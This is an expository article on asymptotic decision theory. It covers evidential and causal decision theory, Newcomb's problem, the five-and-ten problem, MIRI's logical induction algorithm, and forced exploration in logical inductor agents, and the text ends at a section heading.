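# Asymptotic decision theory: choosing well in the limit when an agent cannot compute its own decision

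## The problem before 2016: agents that reason about their own choices

Asymptotic decision theory (ADT) is a theory of how an agent should choose when it cannot fully work out in advance its own choice or the predictions that others make of it. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, proposed it in late 2016. The theory applies to an agent that faces the same kind of problem repeatedly. The agent has a finite list of models of its situation, sets aside those whose predictions don't match the payoffs it receives, and copies the strategy that does best in the most promising model left. The theory is called "asymptotic" because it aims for a good average result in the long run. The researchers were responding to a problem with older theories of choice. An agent that is part of the world it reasons about can often predict its own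 action, and the usual methods for working out what would happen if it acted differently then give wrong answers or none.

### Evidential and causal decision theory

Under most theories of rational choice, an agent should maximise expected utility. It gives every possible outcome o a number U(o), the utility of that outcome, which measures how much the agent wants it. It then scores each act a by averaging these numbers, weighting each outcome by its probability if the agent takes the act:

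EU(a) = Σ_o P(o if a) · U(o)

The agent takes the act with the highest score. The probabilities have to depend on the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates this with a student deciding whether to study for an exam. He reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he does not study. His mistake is ignoring that studying makes passing more likely.

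Decision theorists disagree about what kind of dependence should count. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, treat the competing theories as different readings of the "if" in the formula. Evidential decision theory (EDT) takes it as ordinary conditional probability:

EU_EDT(a) = Σ_o P(o | a) · U(o), where P(o | a) = P(o and a) / P(a)

An agent that follows EDT is in effect asking how good the news would be that it had done a. Causal decision theory (CDT) counts only what the act brings about. In the version that the philosopher David Lewis published in 1981, the formula is

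EU_CDT(a) = Σ_K P(K) · U(a and K)

Each K is a complete hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what it does now. The weights P(K) are the same for every act, so an act is not rated higher for being a sign that the world is already in a good state. Yudkowsky and Soares use an alternative version built on Judea Pearl's causal graphs. The agent sets its act directly in the graph, recalculates everything that causally depends on it, and leaves the rest unchanged.

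The two formulas agree wherever an act is evidence only for what it causes. They give different answers in Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A woman faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if he expected her to take only that box, and has left it empty if he expected her to take both.

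| | He expected one box | He expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| She takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

If she follows EDT, she treats her act as evidence about the prediction. Taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000, and taking both is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000, so she takes one box. With these sums of money, EDT favours one box whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

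If she follows CDT, she reasons that her choice cannot change whether the money is already in the opaque box. Let p be her probability that it is. Taking only the opaque box is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, so she takes both whatever p is.

*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) calculates that, against such a predictor, followers of EDT would win $990,000 on average and followers of CDT would win $11,000. Defenders of one-boxing rest their case mainly on this gap. Causal decision theorists reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that the problem rewards irrational people, since anyone who took one box would have left $1,000 richer by taking both. They can also point to the smoking lesion problem, which goes back to the philosopher Brian Skyrms, as a case where EDT does worse. In this problem, a lesion in the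 artery makes people love smoking and also gives nearly all of them fatal cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. A follower of EDT gives up smoking because it would be evidence of the lesion, and so loses a pleasure and gains no protection. A follower of CDT smokes. Yudkowsky and Soares mention refined versions of EDT under which the agent also smokes, but that agent takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem too.

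*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) finds no consensus in this dispute after 57 years. Neal defends two-boxing in every scenario that someone could actually stage, where the predictor relies on statistical patterns among people, but makes an exception for a nearly perfect predictor. Neal argues that only a simulation of the chooser's thoughts could be that accurate, and that a chooser who might be the simulation has a causal reason to take one box.

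MIRI's researchers were mostly interested in predictors of roughly this sort, people or programs that can inspect an agent's source code. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) gives the extreme case, in which two identical deterministic programs play one round of the prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A program that follows CDT assigns some fixed probability p to the other's cooperating, scores cooperation at 2p and defection at 2p + 1, and defects. Its copy does the same, so each gets 1. The calculation gives weight to the case where one copy cooperates and the other defects, which cannot happen because the same program with the same input has to give the same output. This link between the two programs is logical rather than causal, so a purely causal model leaves it out.

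### Logical omniscience

An agent needs probabilities before it can use either formula. Standard probability theory assumes that the agent is logically omniscient, meaning that it already knows every consequence of what it knows. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes this as the assumption that an agent can perform every relevant computation and settle every relevant mathematical claim.

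The assumption follows from the laws of probability. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), which introduced MIRI's method for estimating facts not yet computed, shows this with the claim that the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from 1 + 1 = 2, because a mathematical truth follows from anything. Probability theory requires a statement to be at least as probable as anything that implies it. A perfect Bayesian, meaning a reasoner who obeys these laws exactly, must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, even before calculating it.

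This leaves real agents without advice in some very simple choices. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a choice between a certain payoff of 0.6 and a payoff equal to the binary digit of π, 0 or 1, at position 10^100. Under Bayesian decision theory, the agent should compute the digit and choose accordingly, which is almost certainly infeasible. Most people would say that if nobody can predict such digits better than chance, the uncertain option is worth about 0.5 and the agent should take the 0.6. Justifying that answer requires a theory that does not assume omniscience.

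More computing power does not help when the agent's own program is part of the world it reasons about, because assuming that the agent knows all logical facts can then lead to a contradiction. The same paper shows this with a choice called the Simplified Adversarial Offer. One option pays 1/2 for certain. The other, a gamble, pays 1 if the agent's program, run on this same problem, picks the certain option, and 0 if it picks the gamble. Suppose the agent knows all logical facts and always picks the better option. If it knows it will pick the certain option, the gamble is worth 1, so it picks the gamble. If it knows it will pick the gamble, the gamble is worth 0, so it picks the certain option. Either way it does the opposite of what it knew it would do, so no such agent can exist.

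Even without a hostile set-up, self-knowledge can make EDT's formula undefined. A logically omniscient agent that knows its own source code knows which act it will take, and gives every other act a probability of zero. The conditional probability P(o | a) for each of those other acts is then 0/0. CDT avoids this division, but Soares and Fallenstein find it underspecified because it requires a causal graph in which the agent's act is a single node that the agent can set directly. An accurate description of a machine contains only transistors, with no such node. They also point out that nobody has given a general rule for what counts as part of "the act", especially for an agent that runs on several machines at once.

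MIRI studied these puzzles because its researchers wanted theoretical reasons to expect that a smarter-than-human machine would decide well in situations its programmers had not foreseen. Soares and Fallenstein argued that testing alone could not justify that expectation, and that nobody could yet define the best available decision, even for an ideal reasoner with unlimited resources.

### The five-and-ten problem

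An agent could try to choose by proving what each of its actions would lead to. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) show how this goes wrong with a simple example, in which an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about the money.

The world program, W, pays out whatever amount the agent program, A, outputs. A has the source code of both programs and spends a fixed, long time searching for proofs of statements of the form "if A outputs 5, then W pays x, and if A outputs 10, then W pays y", where x and y may each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof of such a statement with x greater than y, it outputs 5. If the time runs out, it outputs 10. If the search is long enough, A always takes the $5, although one would expect the search to fail and A to take the $10.

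The statement responsible, S, is "If A outputs 5, then W pays 5, and if A outputs 10, then W pays 0." The argument has five steps.

1. Suppose that S has a proof within reach of the search. A finds it, and since 5 is greater than 0, A outputs 5.
2. W then pays 5, which makes the first half of S true.
3. A does not output 10. In formal logic, an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true whatever comes after it. The second half of S is therefore true too.
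4. It follows that S is true if it is provable. A's proof system can carry out steps 1 to 3 for itself, because they use only the two source codes, and so it proves the sentence "if S is provable, then S is true".
5. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from 1955, any system of this kind that proves "if S is provable, then S is true" also proves S. So S has a proof, and A finds it and takes the $5.

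Every step of this proof is valid. A takes the $5 because it has proved S, and S is true because A takes the $5. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. More thinking would not help, since the proof stays valid, and neither would experience, since A never takes the $10 and so never sees what that choice pays.

This depends partly on how the programmer arranged the search, since A was built to take the $5 if it finds a proof and the $10 by default. An agent that looks for any informative proof, shortest first, would do well in this simple world, where a short proof shows that each bill pays its face value. But if the programmer replaces W with a program that pays the same amounts and is harder to analyse, the spurious proof may become the shortest.

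Soares and Fallenstein discuss a safer order, in which the agent goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and takes the first act that provably leads to one of them. If this agent could prove that it would never take a certain act, it could also prove that the act leads to the best outcome, because anything follows from a false assumption. It would then take the act after all, so no such proof can exist if the logic is consistent. However, the agent needs an oracle that can tell whether a proof exists, and it does not know what to do when outcomes depend on chance or when its logic is too weak to prove what an act leads to.

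Another suggestion is that a real agent is never quite certain what it will do, so the alternatives are improbable rather than impossible. Demski and Garrabrant doubt that this helps much. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can go through the same argument within that 95%. The small probability of an action can also come from the chance of a malfunction. They describe an agent that almost always turns left and would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. The agent reasons that if it turns right, it is probably broken and much else will go badly, so it keeps turning left even if the road to the right is better. The difficulty therefore extends beyond agents that search for proofs, and it returned in 2016 for agents that estimate probabilities.

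Human observers see at once that the $10 is the better choice. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that this is because observers look at the problem from outside. An observer can imagine replacing the agent with another, so she has already separated the agent from the situation it is in. The agent itself doesn't start with this separation. ADT provides one through a list of candidate models, each with a place to insert a strategy, and the agent has to learn which model fits.

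### What a guarantee in the limit promises

An agent with limited computing power cannot get every choice right, so a theory for such agents has to specify a weaker kind of success. Oesterheld and colleagues hold that no theory can tell an agent how best to spend ten hours of computing on an arbitrary problem, or what odds to accept on an unproved conjecture. But a theory can require that an agent facing an endless series of problems learns to handle them. If distant binary digits of π are unpredictable in practice, the agent must eventually bet on them at even odds, though it may take time to learn to do so.

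Regret makes this precise. Let r_t be the payoff that the agent gets on day t, and b_t the payoff of some benchmark, such as a fixed strategy, both between 0 and 1. The agent's regret after T days is its total shortfall:

R_T = (b_1 − r_1) + (b_2 − r_2) + … + (b_T − r_T)

Regret is sublinear if the average R_T / T shrinks to zero or less as T grows. Consider an agent that loses 1 on every day whose number is a perfect square and otherwise matches the benchmark. It makes 100 mistakes in the first 10,000 days and 1,000 in the first million, so its average loss falls from 0.01 to 0.001 and keeps falling. Its regret is sublinear, although it never stops making mistakes. If the agent instead loses 1 on every hundredth day, its average loss stays at 0.01 and its regret is not sublinear. Regret is also sublinear for an agent that wastes its first billion days and then matches the benchmark.

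The guarantee therefore has no deadline and doesn't cover any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their method has poor bounds on how fast it converges. Jesse Clifton and a co-author, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubt that standards of this sort give an agent with limited resources much guidance on their own. That is a fair complaint about their practical use. Such standards are still somewhat useful for testing a theory, because an agent that takes the $5 every day loses half of the available money each time, and its average loss never falls.

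ADT's main measure of success compares two agents on the same problem. Write F_t(a) for the payoff on day t of problem F when agent a is the one facing it. In *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)*, a later restatement of the theory, a dominates b on F if

limsup_{T→∞} (1/T) · Σ_{t=1}^{T} (F_t(b) − F_t(a)) ≤ 0

This means that a's long-run average is at least as high as b's or, in other words, that a has sublinear regret relative to b. Philosophers also apply "dominance" to single acts, saying that taking both boxes dominates taking one because it pays more whatever the predictor did. The two uses can give opposite rankings. Suppose Newcomb's problem recurs daily and an agent always takes one box. If the benchmark is to take both boxes as the predictor filled them for this agent, the benchmark earns $1,000 more every day, and the agent's regret is not sublinear. If instead an agent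 that always takes both boxes replaces this one, and the predictor examines the new agent, the new agent averages $11,000 a day against the one-boxer's $990,000, so the one-boxer dominates it. The ranking therefore depends on which parts of the situation F allows to change when one agent replaces another.

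## Logical induction, the 2016 method for estimating facts not yet computed

An agent that follows ADT compares strategies by payoffs it often has no time to compute, so it estimates them with a logical inductor, a program that sets a price on every sentence of a formal language and revises the prices every day. Garrabrant and colleagues began with 17 properties that earlier writers had wanted from a reasoner who is uncertain about logic. They designed their method to have only two of these: a computer can run it in principle, and nobody can reliably win money from it in practice. They then proved that ten others follow.

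### Prices, traders and exploitation

The language is usually that of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, and it can also express claims about what a computer program outputs. A share in a sentence φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. P_t(φ) is the price of a share on day t, and a price of $0.75 represents a probability of 75%. The inductor must buy or sell any number of shares at its stated prices.

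Established facts come from the deductive process, a program that outputs a growing list of sentences, D_1 ⊆ D_2 ⊆ D_3 ⊆ … In the standard example, D_t contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most t characters. The list can also include observations, such as the pixels of a webcam image, so an agent can use a single market for both theorems and observations.

A trader is a program that bets at the inductor's prices. Each day it produces a rule that turns the prices so far, including today's, into a list of purchases and sales. It must produce the rule for day t within a number of steps polynomial in t, such as t² or t³. The amounts it trades must also vary continuously with the prices, so a tiny change in price cannot turn a large purchase into a large sale. A trader can be useful without determining which sentences are true. For example, one simple trader compares the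 prices of φ and "not not φ", then buys the cheaper one and sells the more expensive one, whatever φ is about.

Many of a trader's shares are in sentences that have not been settled yet, so their value depends on whether those sentences turn out to be true. Garrabrant and colleagues value the shares in every "plausible world", an assignment of true or false to all sentences that makes everything in D_t true and respects the meaning of "and", "or" and "not". A plausible world may still contradict theorems that the deductive process has not yet published. A trader exploits the market if the values of its holdings, taken over all days and all worlds plausible on those days, are bounded below but not above.

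Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. Until the deductive process publishes the sentence, the trader risks 50 cents a day. After that, every share is worth $1 in all plausible worlds, and the trader gains 50 cents a day without end, so it exploits the market. A trader can also profit from sentences that are never proved or disproved. Suppose the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ alone. Ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost $5 in total, and once the deductive process publishes "φ or ψ", they are worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

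A market is a logical inductor if it meets the logical induction criterion, which requires that no efficiently computable trader exploit it. The criterion is a weaker version of the standard in an older argument for the laws of probability, which requires that a person be safe from Dutch books. A Dutch book is a set of bets that she considers fair but that together guarantee her a loss. A bookmaker can make one from any logical fact she doesn't know, so only a logically omniscient person is safe from all of them. The logical induction criterion requires protection only from traders that run in polynomial time, and even these may win a limited amount.

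### How the algorithm sets prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by giving an algorithm. It combines the traders into one large trader and sets prices at which that trader can win very little.

1. The algorithm lists every efficiently computable trader by pairing every program with every polynomial time limit. If a program overruns its limit, it makes no trade that day. Trader number k joins on day k, so each day's calculation involves only finitely many traders.
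2. For each trader k and each whole number m, the algorithm makes a copy with a budget of m dollars. It scales down the copy's trades whenever they could take its losses beyond the budget in some plausible world.
3. It multiplies the trades of each copy by 2^(−k−m) and adds them all up. The combined trader can lose at most $2 in total, because Σ_k Σ_m m · 2^(−k−m) = 2. If any single trader could exploit the market, the combined trader could too, since it would receive a fixed fraction of an unlimited gain and lose at most $2 on everything else.
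4. It sets prices for day t at which the combined trader's new trades gain at most 2^(−t) dollars in any world. Over all days this adds up to no more than $1. The combined trader therefore does not exploit the market, and so no trader on the list does.

The fourth step looks circular, because the trades depend on the prices and the prices have to anticipate the trades. Continuity solves this. Take any trial price p for a sentence and let x be the number of shares that the combined trader would buy at the trial prices, with sales counted as negative. Then adjust the price to

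max(0, min(1, p + x))

Each sentence's price goes up if the trader buys it and down if the trader sells it, but stays between 0 and 1. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, this continuous adjustment leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only sentences that cost $1 and sells only sentences that cost nothing, so it cannot gain in any world. The algorithm tries sets of fractions as prices until it finds one close enough to the unchanged prices to meet the 2^(−t) limit.

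### What the prices are guaranteed to do

Most of the guarantees concern a sequence of sentences φ_1, φ_2, φ_3, …, one for each day, that a program can write out in polynomial time. The sentences may still be very hard to prove. Below, "≈" means that the difference between the two sides shrinks to zero as t grows.

The price of each sentence φ converges to a limit, P_∞(φ). If the price instead fell below 40 cents and rose above 60 cents infinitely often, a trader could buy one share each time it was low, sell it each time it was high, and gain at least 20 cents per round. The limiting prices obey the laws of probability. They are 1 for theorems, 0 for sentences that the axioms refute, and strictly between 0 and 1 for sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute.

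An agent that must act before a proof arrives needs more than this. If every φ_t is a theorem, then

P_t(φ_t) ≈ 1

even if the deductive process won't publish φ_t until long after day t. Consider a very slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although no proof covers all inputs at once. For each t, the sentence "on input t, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" is quick to write down and slow to check. If such sentences kept selling for less than 95 cents, a trader could buy a share, wait for the program to finish, collect at least 5 cents and start again. The price on day t of the sentence about input t must therefore approach $1. The prices come to respect relations between sentences in the same way. The three sentences saying that the output is 0, that it is 1 and that it is 2 have prices that add up to nearly 1, even while nobody can tell which is true.

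The prices are also calibrated. If P_t(φ_t) is close to 0.8 on infinitely many days, and the proportion of true sentences on those days converges, it converges to about 0.8. A more general result covers any way of picking out days that depends continuously on the prices and that a program can compute efficiently. Let v_i be 1 if φ_i is true and 0 if it is false, for sentences that the axioms settle, and let w_i be a weight between 0 and 1 for day i, where the weights add up to infinity. The average bias after t days is

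B_t = Σ_{i≤t} w_i · (P_i(φ_i) − v_i) / Σ_{i≤t} w_i

This average comes arbitrarily close to zero again and again, and if it converges, it converges to zero. It may fail to converge when sentences come in blocks and all the sentences in a block share one unpredictable truth value. Suppose the blocks contain 1, 10, 100, 1,000 sentences and so on. A price of 50 cents is right for each sentence, but at the end of each block most of the sentences so far have that block's truth value, so the average keeps swinging above and below zero. The average does converge to zero if the weighted days are far enough apart that the answer to each sentence is available before the next one comes up.

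ADT needs estimates of payoffs as well as probabilities. Let X be a quantity between 0 and 1 that a formula defines exactly but that nobody may have computed yet. Its expectation on day t is

E_t[X] = (1/t) · Σ_{i=0}^{t−1} P_t("X > i/t")

For example, suppose that on day 4 the prices of "X > 0", "X > 1/4", "X > 1/2" and "X > 3/4" are 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. E_4[X] is their average, 0.5. The estimate becomes finer as t grows, and expectations are approximately linear: E_t[aX_t + bY_t] ≈ a · E_t[X_t] + b · E_t[Y_t]. In ADT, X is typically the payoff that an embedder, one of the agent's candidate models, gives for a strategy.

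Conditional prices follow the ordinary definition of conditional probability:

P_t(φ | ψ) = P_t(φ and ψ) / P_t(ψ)

Garrabrant and colleagues cap the ratio at 1 because early prices can be inconsistent. If "φ and ψ" cost 12 cents on day 17 and ψ alone cost 1 cent, the uncapped ratio would be 12. They prove that the prices conditional on ψ form a logical inductor for the original axioms with ψ added, so all the guarantees carry over. But if the axioms refute ψ, its price goes to zero and the theorem does not guarantee that the ratio is sensible. This is why conditional prices can mislead an agent about the acts it does not take.

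An agent that chooses by these prices also has to predict its own behaviour, and therefore the prices themselves. The language can describe the inductor's program, so the market includes sentences such as "0.6 < P_t(φ_t) < 0.7". On days when P_t(φ_t) is inside the interval, the price of that sentence tends to 1, and on days when it is outside, the price tends to 0. The exception is when P_t(φ_t) lies within a small margin of 0.6 or 0.7, and this margin shrinks to zero over time. A similar result holds for later estimates. If f(t) is a later day that a program can work out in reasonable time, then

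E_t[X_t] ≈ E_t[E_{f(t)}[X_t]]

In the long run, then, an inductor does not estimate X_t at 0.3 today while predicting that its estimate tomorrow will average 0.6.

### Two examples: distant digits and a sentence about its own price

Let φ_t be the sentence "the digit of π at position Ack(t, t) is a 7". Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that Ack(4, 4) has far more digits than anyone could write down. The sentence is short, but the deductive process cannot prove or disprove it until long after day t.

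Suppose the price of φ_t were below 8 cents on infinitely many days. A trader could buy on those days, keeping its unsettled holdings to one share in total and waiting for old sentences to be settled before buying more. If one in ten of its shares pays $1, it receives an average of 10 cents for each share that cost less than 8, and its winnings grow without limit. If the price were above 12 cents infinitely often, another trader could profit by selling in the same way. The same argument works for any gap, however small, so P_t(φ_t) ≈ 0.1. The same is true for each of the other nine digits. Once someone computes the digit a sentence is about, the price of that sentence moves to 0 or 1.

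This assumes that these digits look random to the traders, meaning that no efficient rule, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out days on which a 7 is more or less common than one in ten. If π's binary digits look random in the same way, an agent that must choose every day between a guaranteed payoff of 0.6 and a payoff equal to a distant binary digit of π learns to take the 0.6.

The other example is a sentence L_t that states "the price of L_t on day t is below 80 cents". Kurt Gödel's diagonal lemma, a standard tool for building self-referential sentences, makes it possible to write L_t in the language of arithmetic. If the price is below 80 cents, L_t is true and a share is worth $1, so traders should buy. Otherwise, L_t is false and a share is worth nothing, so they should sell. If a trader switched abruptly from buying to selling at 80 cents, the market could not settle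 at any price.

Traders have to switch gradually, however. Suppose the combined trader buys one share at 79 cents, sells one at 81 cents, and changes smoothly in between. Somewhere between those prices it neither buys nor sells, and the market can settle there. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that P_t(L_t) ≈ 0.8. The price cannot be exactly 80 cents every day, because L_t would then always be false and a trader could make 80 cents a day by selling. It ends up so close to 80 cents that traders can't tell which side it is on. By the calibration result, the proportion of days on which the price is just below 80 cents, making L_t true, keeps returning to about 80%.

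The Simplified Adversarial Offer has a similar structure. An inductor avoids the contradiction there because its prices for the agent's possible choices can stay between 0 and 1.

### Speed, cost and the order of the traders

All these guarantees hold only in the limit. If someone set every price to zero on the 23rd day, the market would still be a logical inductor, because traders can gain only a limited amount from one day of bad prices.

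There is also no general way to calculate how long the prices take to become accurate. Suppose a program could compute, for any sentence φ and margin ε, a day after which the price of φ stays above 1 − ε if φ is a theorem. Another program could then decide whether φ is a theorem by running two searches in parallel. One looks for a proof of φ. The other looks for a day after the computed day on which the price is still 1 − ε or lower, trying smaller and smaller values of ε. The first search succeeds if φ is a theorem, and the second succeeds if it is not, because the price then settles below 1. But no program can decide this for every sentence when the axioms are as strong as those of Peano arithmetic.

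The algorithm is also far too slow to run. A time limit of t^100 counts as polynomial, so a trader with that limit may take 10^100 steps on day 10, and the algorithm has to simulate it. Garrabrant and colleagues say that logical inductors "are not intended for practical use". They compare their work to Ray Solomonoff's theory of inductive inference, which describes an ideal method for predicting observations. No computer can carry out that method exactly, but it resembles practical methods of combining many predictors. An agent also can't direct the algorithm's effort towards the sentences that matter for its decision.

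Another objection is that the criterion demands too much of a reasoner with limited resources. In the example of π, the inductor might instead have to price the binary digit at position t on day t. A sensible person would put each digit at 50% until she had computed it, since the earlier digits don't help her guess the next one. But a trader can compute the digit in polynomial time and bet on it. To avoid endless losses, the inductor must price the digit on day t ever closer to its correct value, 0 or 1, as t grows. It has no simple pattern to use, so it in effect has to calculate the digits. The same goes for every sequence of facts that some polynomial-time program can work out.

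Garrabrant and colleagues anticipate part of this. They chose polynomial time for mathematical convenience, and their construction would work equally well with traders limited to linear time, which would give a weaker inductor that needs less computation. The traders could also be limited to those with short or simple programs. Either change lowers the standard, but the market would still have to guard against every trader in the smaller class, since any trader it left out could make unlimited gains. The objection is therefore right about the amount of computation, but it does not show that an inductor must contain any information its traders could not compute.

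The order of the list of traders matters too. Trader k has a total weight of 2^(−k), so the first trader has a weight of one half, while the fortieth has a weight of about one trillionth and can't begin until day 40. Early prices therefore depend heavily on which traders come first. The criterion allows any order, so two programmers who list the traders differently will both have logical inductors, but their early prices may be far apart. In pure prediction, later evidence corrects the errors about any sentence that the deductive process eventually settles. But an agent that chooses by these prices influences what evidence it gets. If a low early estimate keeps it from ever taking an act, it never observes the payoff that would correct the estimate.

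## The first attempt in 2016: conditional expectations and forced exploration

MIRI began applying logical inductors to decision problems in 2016, according to its review of that year. The simplest way was to put an inductor's prices into EDT's formula. *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* describes ADT's predecessor as this agent with some forced exploration added.

Let A_t be the agent's act on day t. The agent takes the act a for which the inductor expects the highest true utility, given that the agent takes a:

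E_t[U_t | A_t = a]

This is the ordinary expectation with conditional prices in place of plain ones. The formula seems to avoid the division by zero that stops a logically omniscient follower of EDT. An inductor is rarely certain, so the price of an act the agent won't take can stay slightly above zero every day, and the ratio is then defined. But its value need not be accurate if the price of the act tends to zero.

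### Taking the $5 for ever

In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant (2017) tries this agent on the five-and-ten problem, where taking the $5 pays 0.5 and taking the $10 pays 1. The agent takes the $5 if the conditional estimate for the $5 is higher, and the $10 otherwise. Garrabrant describes a logical inductor with which the agent settles permanently on the $5, although one would expect it to learn to take the $10.

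In this inductor, one trader starts with most of the wealth. It trades in conditional contracts, which are bets that lapse if a condition turns out false. A trader can build one from ordinary shares. To bet on φ if ψ, at a price of c, it buys one share of "φ and ψ" and sells c shares of ψ. If ψ is false, all these shares are worthless. If ψ is true, the trader gains 1 − c when φ is true and loses c when φ is false. If c is the market's conditional price, the purchase and the sale cancel out, so the contract costs nothing to enter. To bet against φ, the trader does the reverse. Each day goes as follows.

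1. The rich trader bets that U_t will be about 0.5 if the agent takes the $5, and about 0 if it takes the $10. No other trader can afford to move these prices much, so they become the agent's estimates.
2. The agent compares 0.5 with 0 and takes the $5.
3. The deductive process publishes the act and the payoff. The bets about the $5 were accurate, so the rich trader loses nothing on them. The bets about the $10 lapse.
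4. The rich trader still has its wealth the next day and makes the same bets again.

Another trader may have the right estimate for the $10. It can buy contracts that cost almost nothing and would pay almost $1 each if the agent took the $10. But the agent never does, so these contracts lapse too, and the accurate trader never earns enough to correct the price.

This is compatible with everything that Garrabrant and colleagues proved about inductors. The sentence "if the agent takes the $10, it gets 1" is a theorem, and its price does tend to 1. But suppose "the agent takes the $10" has a price of 0.001 and "the agent takes the $10 and gets 0" has a price of 0.00099. The "if" sentence is false only when the agent takes the $10 and gets 0, so its price can be 0.99901. Yet the probability of getting 0, conditional on taking the $10, is 0.00099 / 0.001 = 0.99. Both small prices can shrink towards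 zero while their ratio stays at 0.99.

Sam Eisenstat pointed out in a comment on Garrabrant's post that this particular problem would be solved by a stricter inductor, one that obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" exactly and gives a price of exactly 1 to anything already proved. The price of "the agent takes the $10 and gets 0" would then be exactly 0, and so would the false ratio. This helps only if the agent has time to prove what each act pays. Researchers wanted to use inductors for problems where the agent can't do that and has to generalise from experience.

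The logical induction criterion does not exclude the rich trader, although such a trader may look artificial. Eisenstat defended it as a form of worst-case analysis, which researchers use because the exact behaviour of inductors is so hard to work out. Eisenstat expected problems found this way to correspond to real ones, but called that a difficult question.

The same manipulation can keep an agent away from any option it has not tried. The talk *What Would I Do?* (Garrabrant 2020) gives an example in which going left always wins and going right wins half the time. If the market's estimate of the chance of winning is about 0 for left and about 1/2 for right, the agent always goes right and gets no evidence about left. In the discussion, David Manheim compares this to a robot in Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real*. The robot never crosses the street, even when no cars are coming, because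 it has never crossed and so doesn't know whether it would be hit.

### How exploration works

The usual remedy is exploration, which means that the agent takes every act on rare occasions whatever its estimates are. Garrabrant's version needs no random number generator. The agent fixes a small number ε, such as 0.01, and follows three rules in order:

1. If P_t(A_t = 5) < ε, take the $5.
2. If P_t(A_t = 10) < ε, take the $10.
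3. Otherwise, take the bill with the higher conditional estimate.

In other words, the agent takes any action that the market prices as very unlikely. Suppose that the third rule favours the $5. The price of "the agent takes the $10" then approaches ε, for the same reason that the price of L_t approached 80 cents. The agent takes the $10 whenever that price falls just below ε.

The calibration result implies that the proportion of days on which the agent explores keeps returning to about ε. Garrabrant notes that these days may come in long runs, so they need not look like independent coin tosses. Traders still can't predict them.

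Exploration makes the manipulation expensive. With ε at 0.01, the agent takes the $10 on about one day in a hundred and gets a payoff of 1. If the rich trader sells one contract a day at a price near zero, it loses nearly $1 on each of these days and eventually runs out of money. Other traders then push the estimate for the $10 up to 1, and the third rule starts to select it. Garrabrant reports that this agent converges to taking the $10 on all but a proportion ε of days.

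This works only if the agent actually takes the act. A reader of Garrabrant's post suggested that the market could instead give extra wealth to traders that bet on each act, so that every act always seemed at least slightly likely. Eisenstat replied that the rich trader would still lose nothing, because its contracts lapse unless the agent takes the act.

Exploring at a fixed rate has a permanent cost. If ε is 0.01, the agent loses 0.5 on about one day in a hundred by taking the $5, so its regret against always taking the $10 is not sublinear. The obvious response is to explore less and less, but then the rich trader may be able to afford its losses. *Density Zero Exploration* (2017), which sets out an idea of Garrabrant's, compares several rates:

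- If the agent explores with probability 1/2^t on day t, it explores about once in its whole existence, since the probabilities add up to 1. A rich trader can survive that.
- If the probability is 1/t, it still shrinks to zero, but the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no limit. A trader that bets against a good act every day runs out of money.
- With the same 1/t rate, a trader can bet only on days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The probabilities on those days add up to 1, so the trader survives and the agent gets those days wrong. This matters if those days are especially important.

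The solution is to explore enough on every set of days that a trader could pick out. The agent gives each efficiently computable set X of days a positive weight p(X), with the weights adding up to 1. On the k-th day in X, that set contributes p(X)/k to the probability of exploring. Over the days in any infinite set X, the total probabilities of exploring add up to infinity. The total probability on each day still shrinks to zero, so the loss from exploring disappears from the long-run average, at least if acts have only short-term effects.

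Exploration that depends on the market's own prices needs similar care. If ε shrinks at a rate that is quick to compute, a rich trader can pick days so far apart that ε has a finite sum over them. On those days, the trader can hold the price of the good act slightly above ε by buying shares that turn out worthless, at a limited total cost. The exploration rule then never applies on those days, so the agent never tries the act.

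Delays in learning whether the agent explored can also undermine the natural proof that it keeps exploring. The proof uses a trader that sells shares in "the agent explores today" whenever they are overpriced. *A Difficulty With Density-Zero Exploration* (2018) points out that if the results arrive very late, this trader may run up unlimited debts, or trade too rarely to win much if it waits for them. A later comment there resolves this by assuming that, on some suitable sequence of days, the result arrives within a delay that a program can compute in reasonable time.

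### A failure to learn, or a taste for $5 bills?

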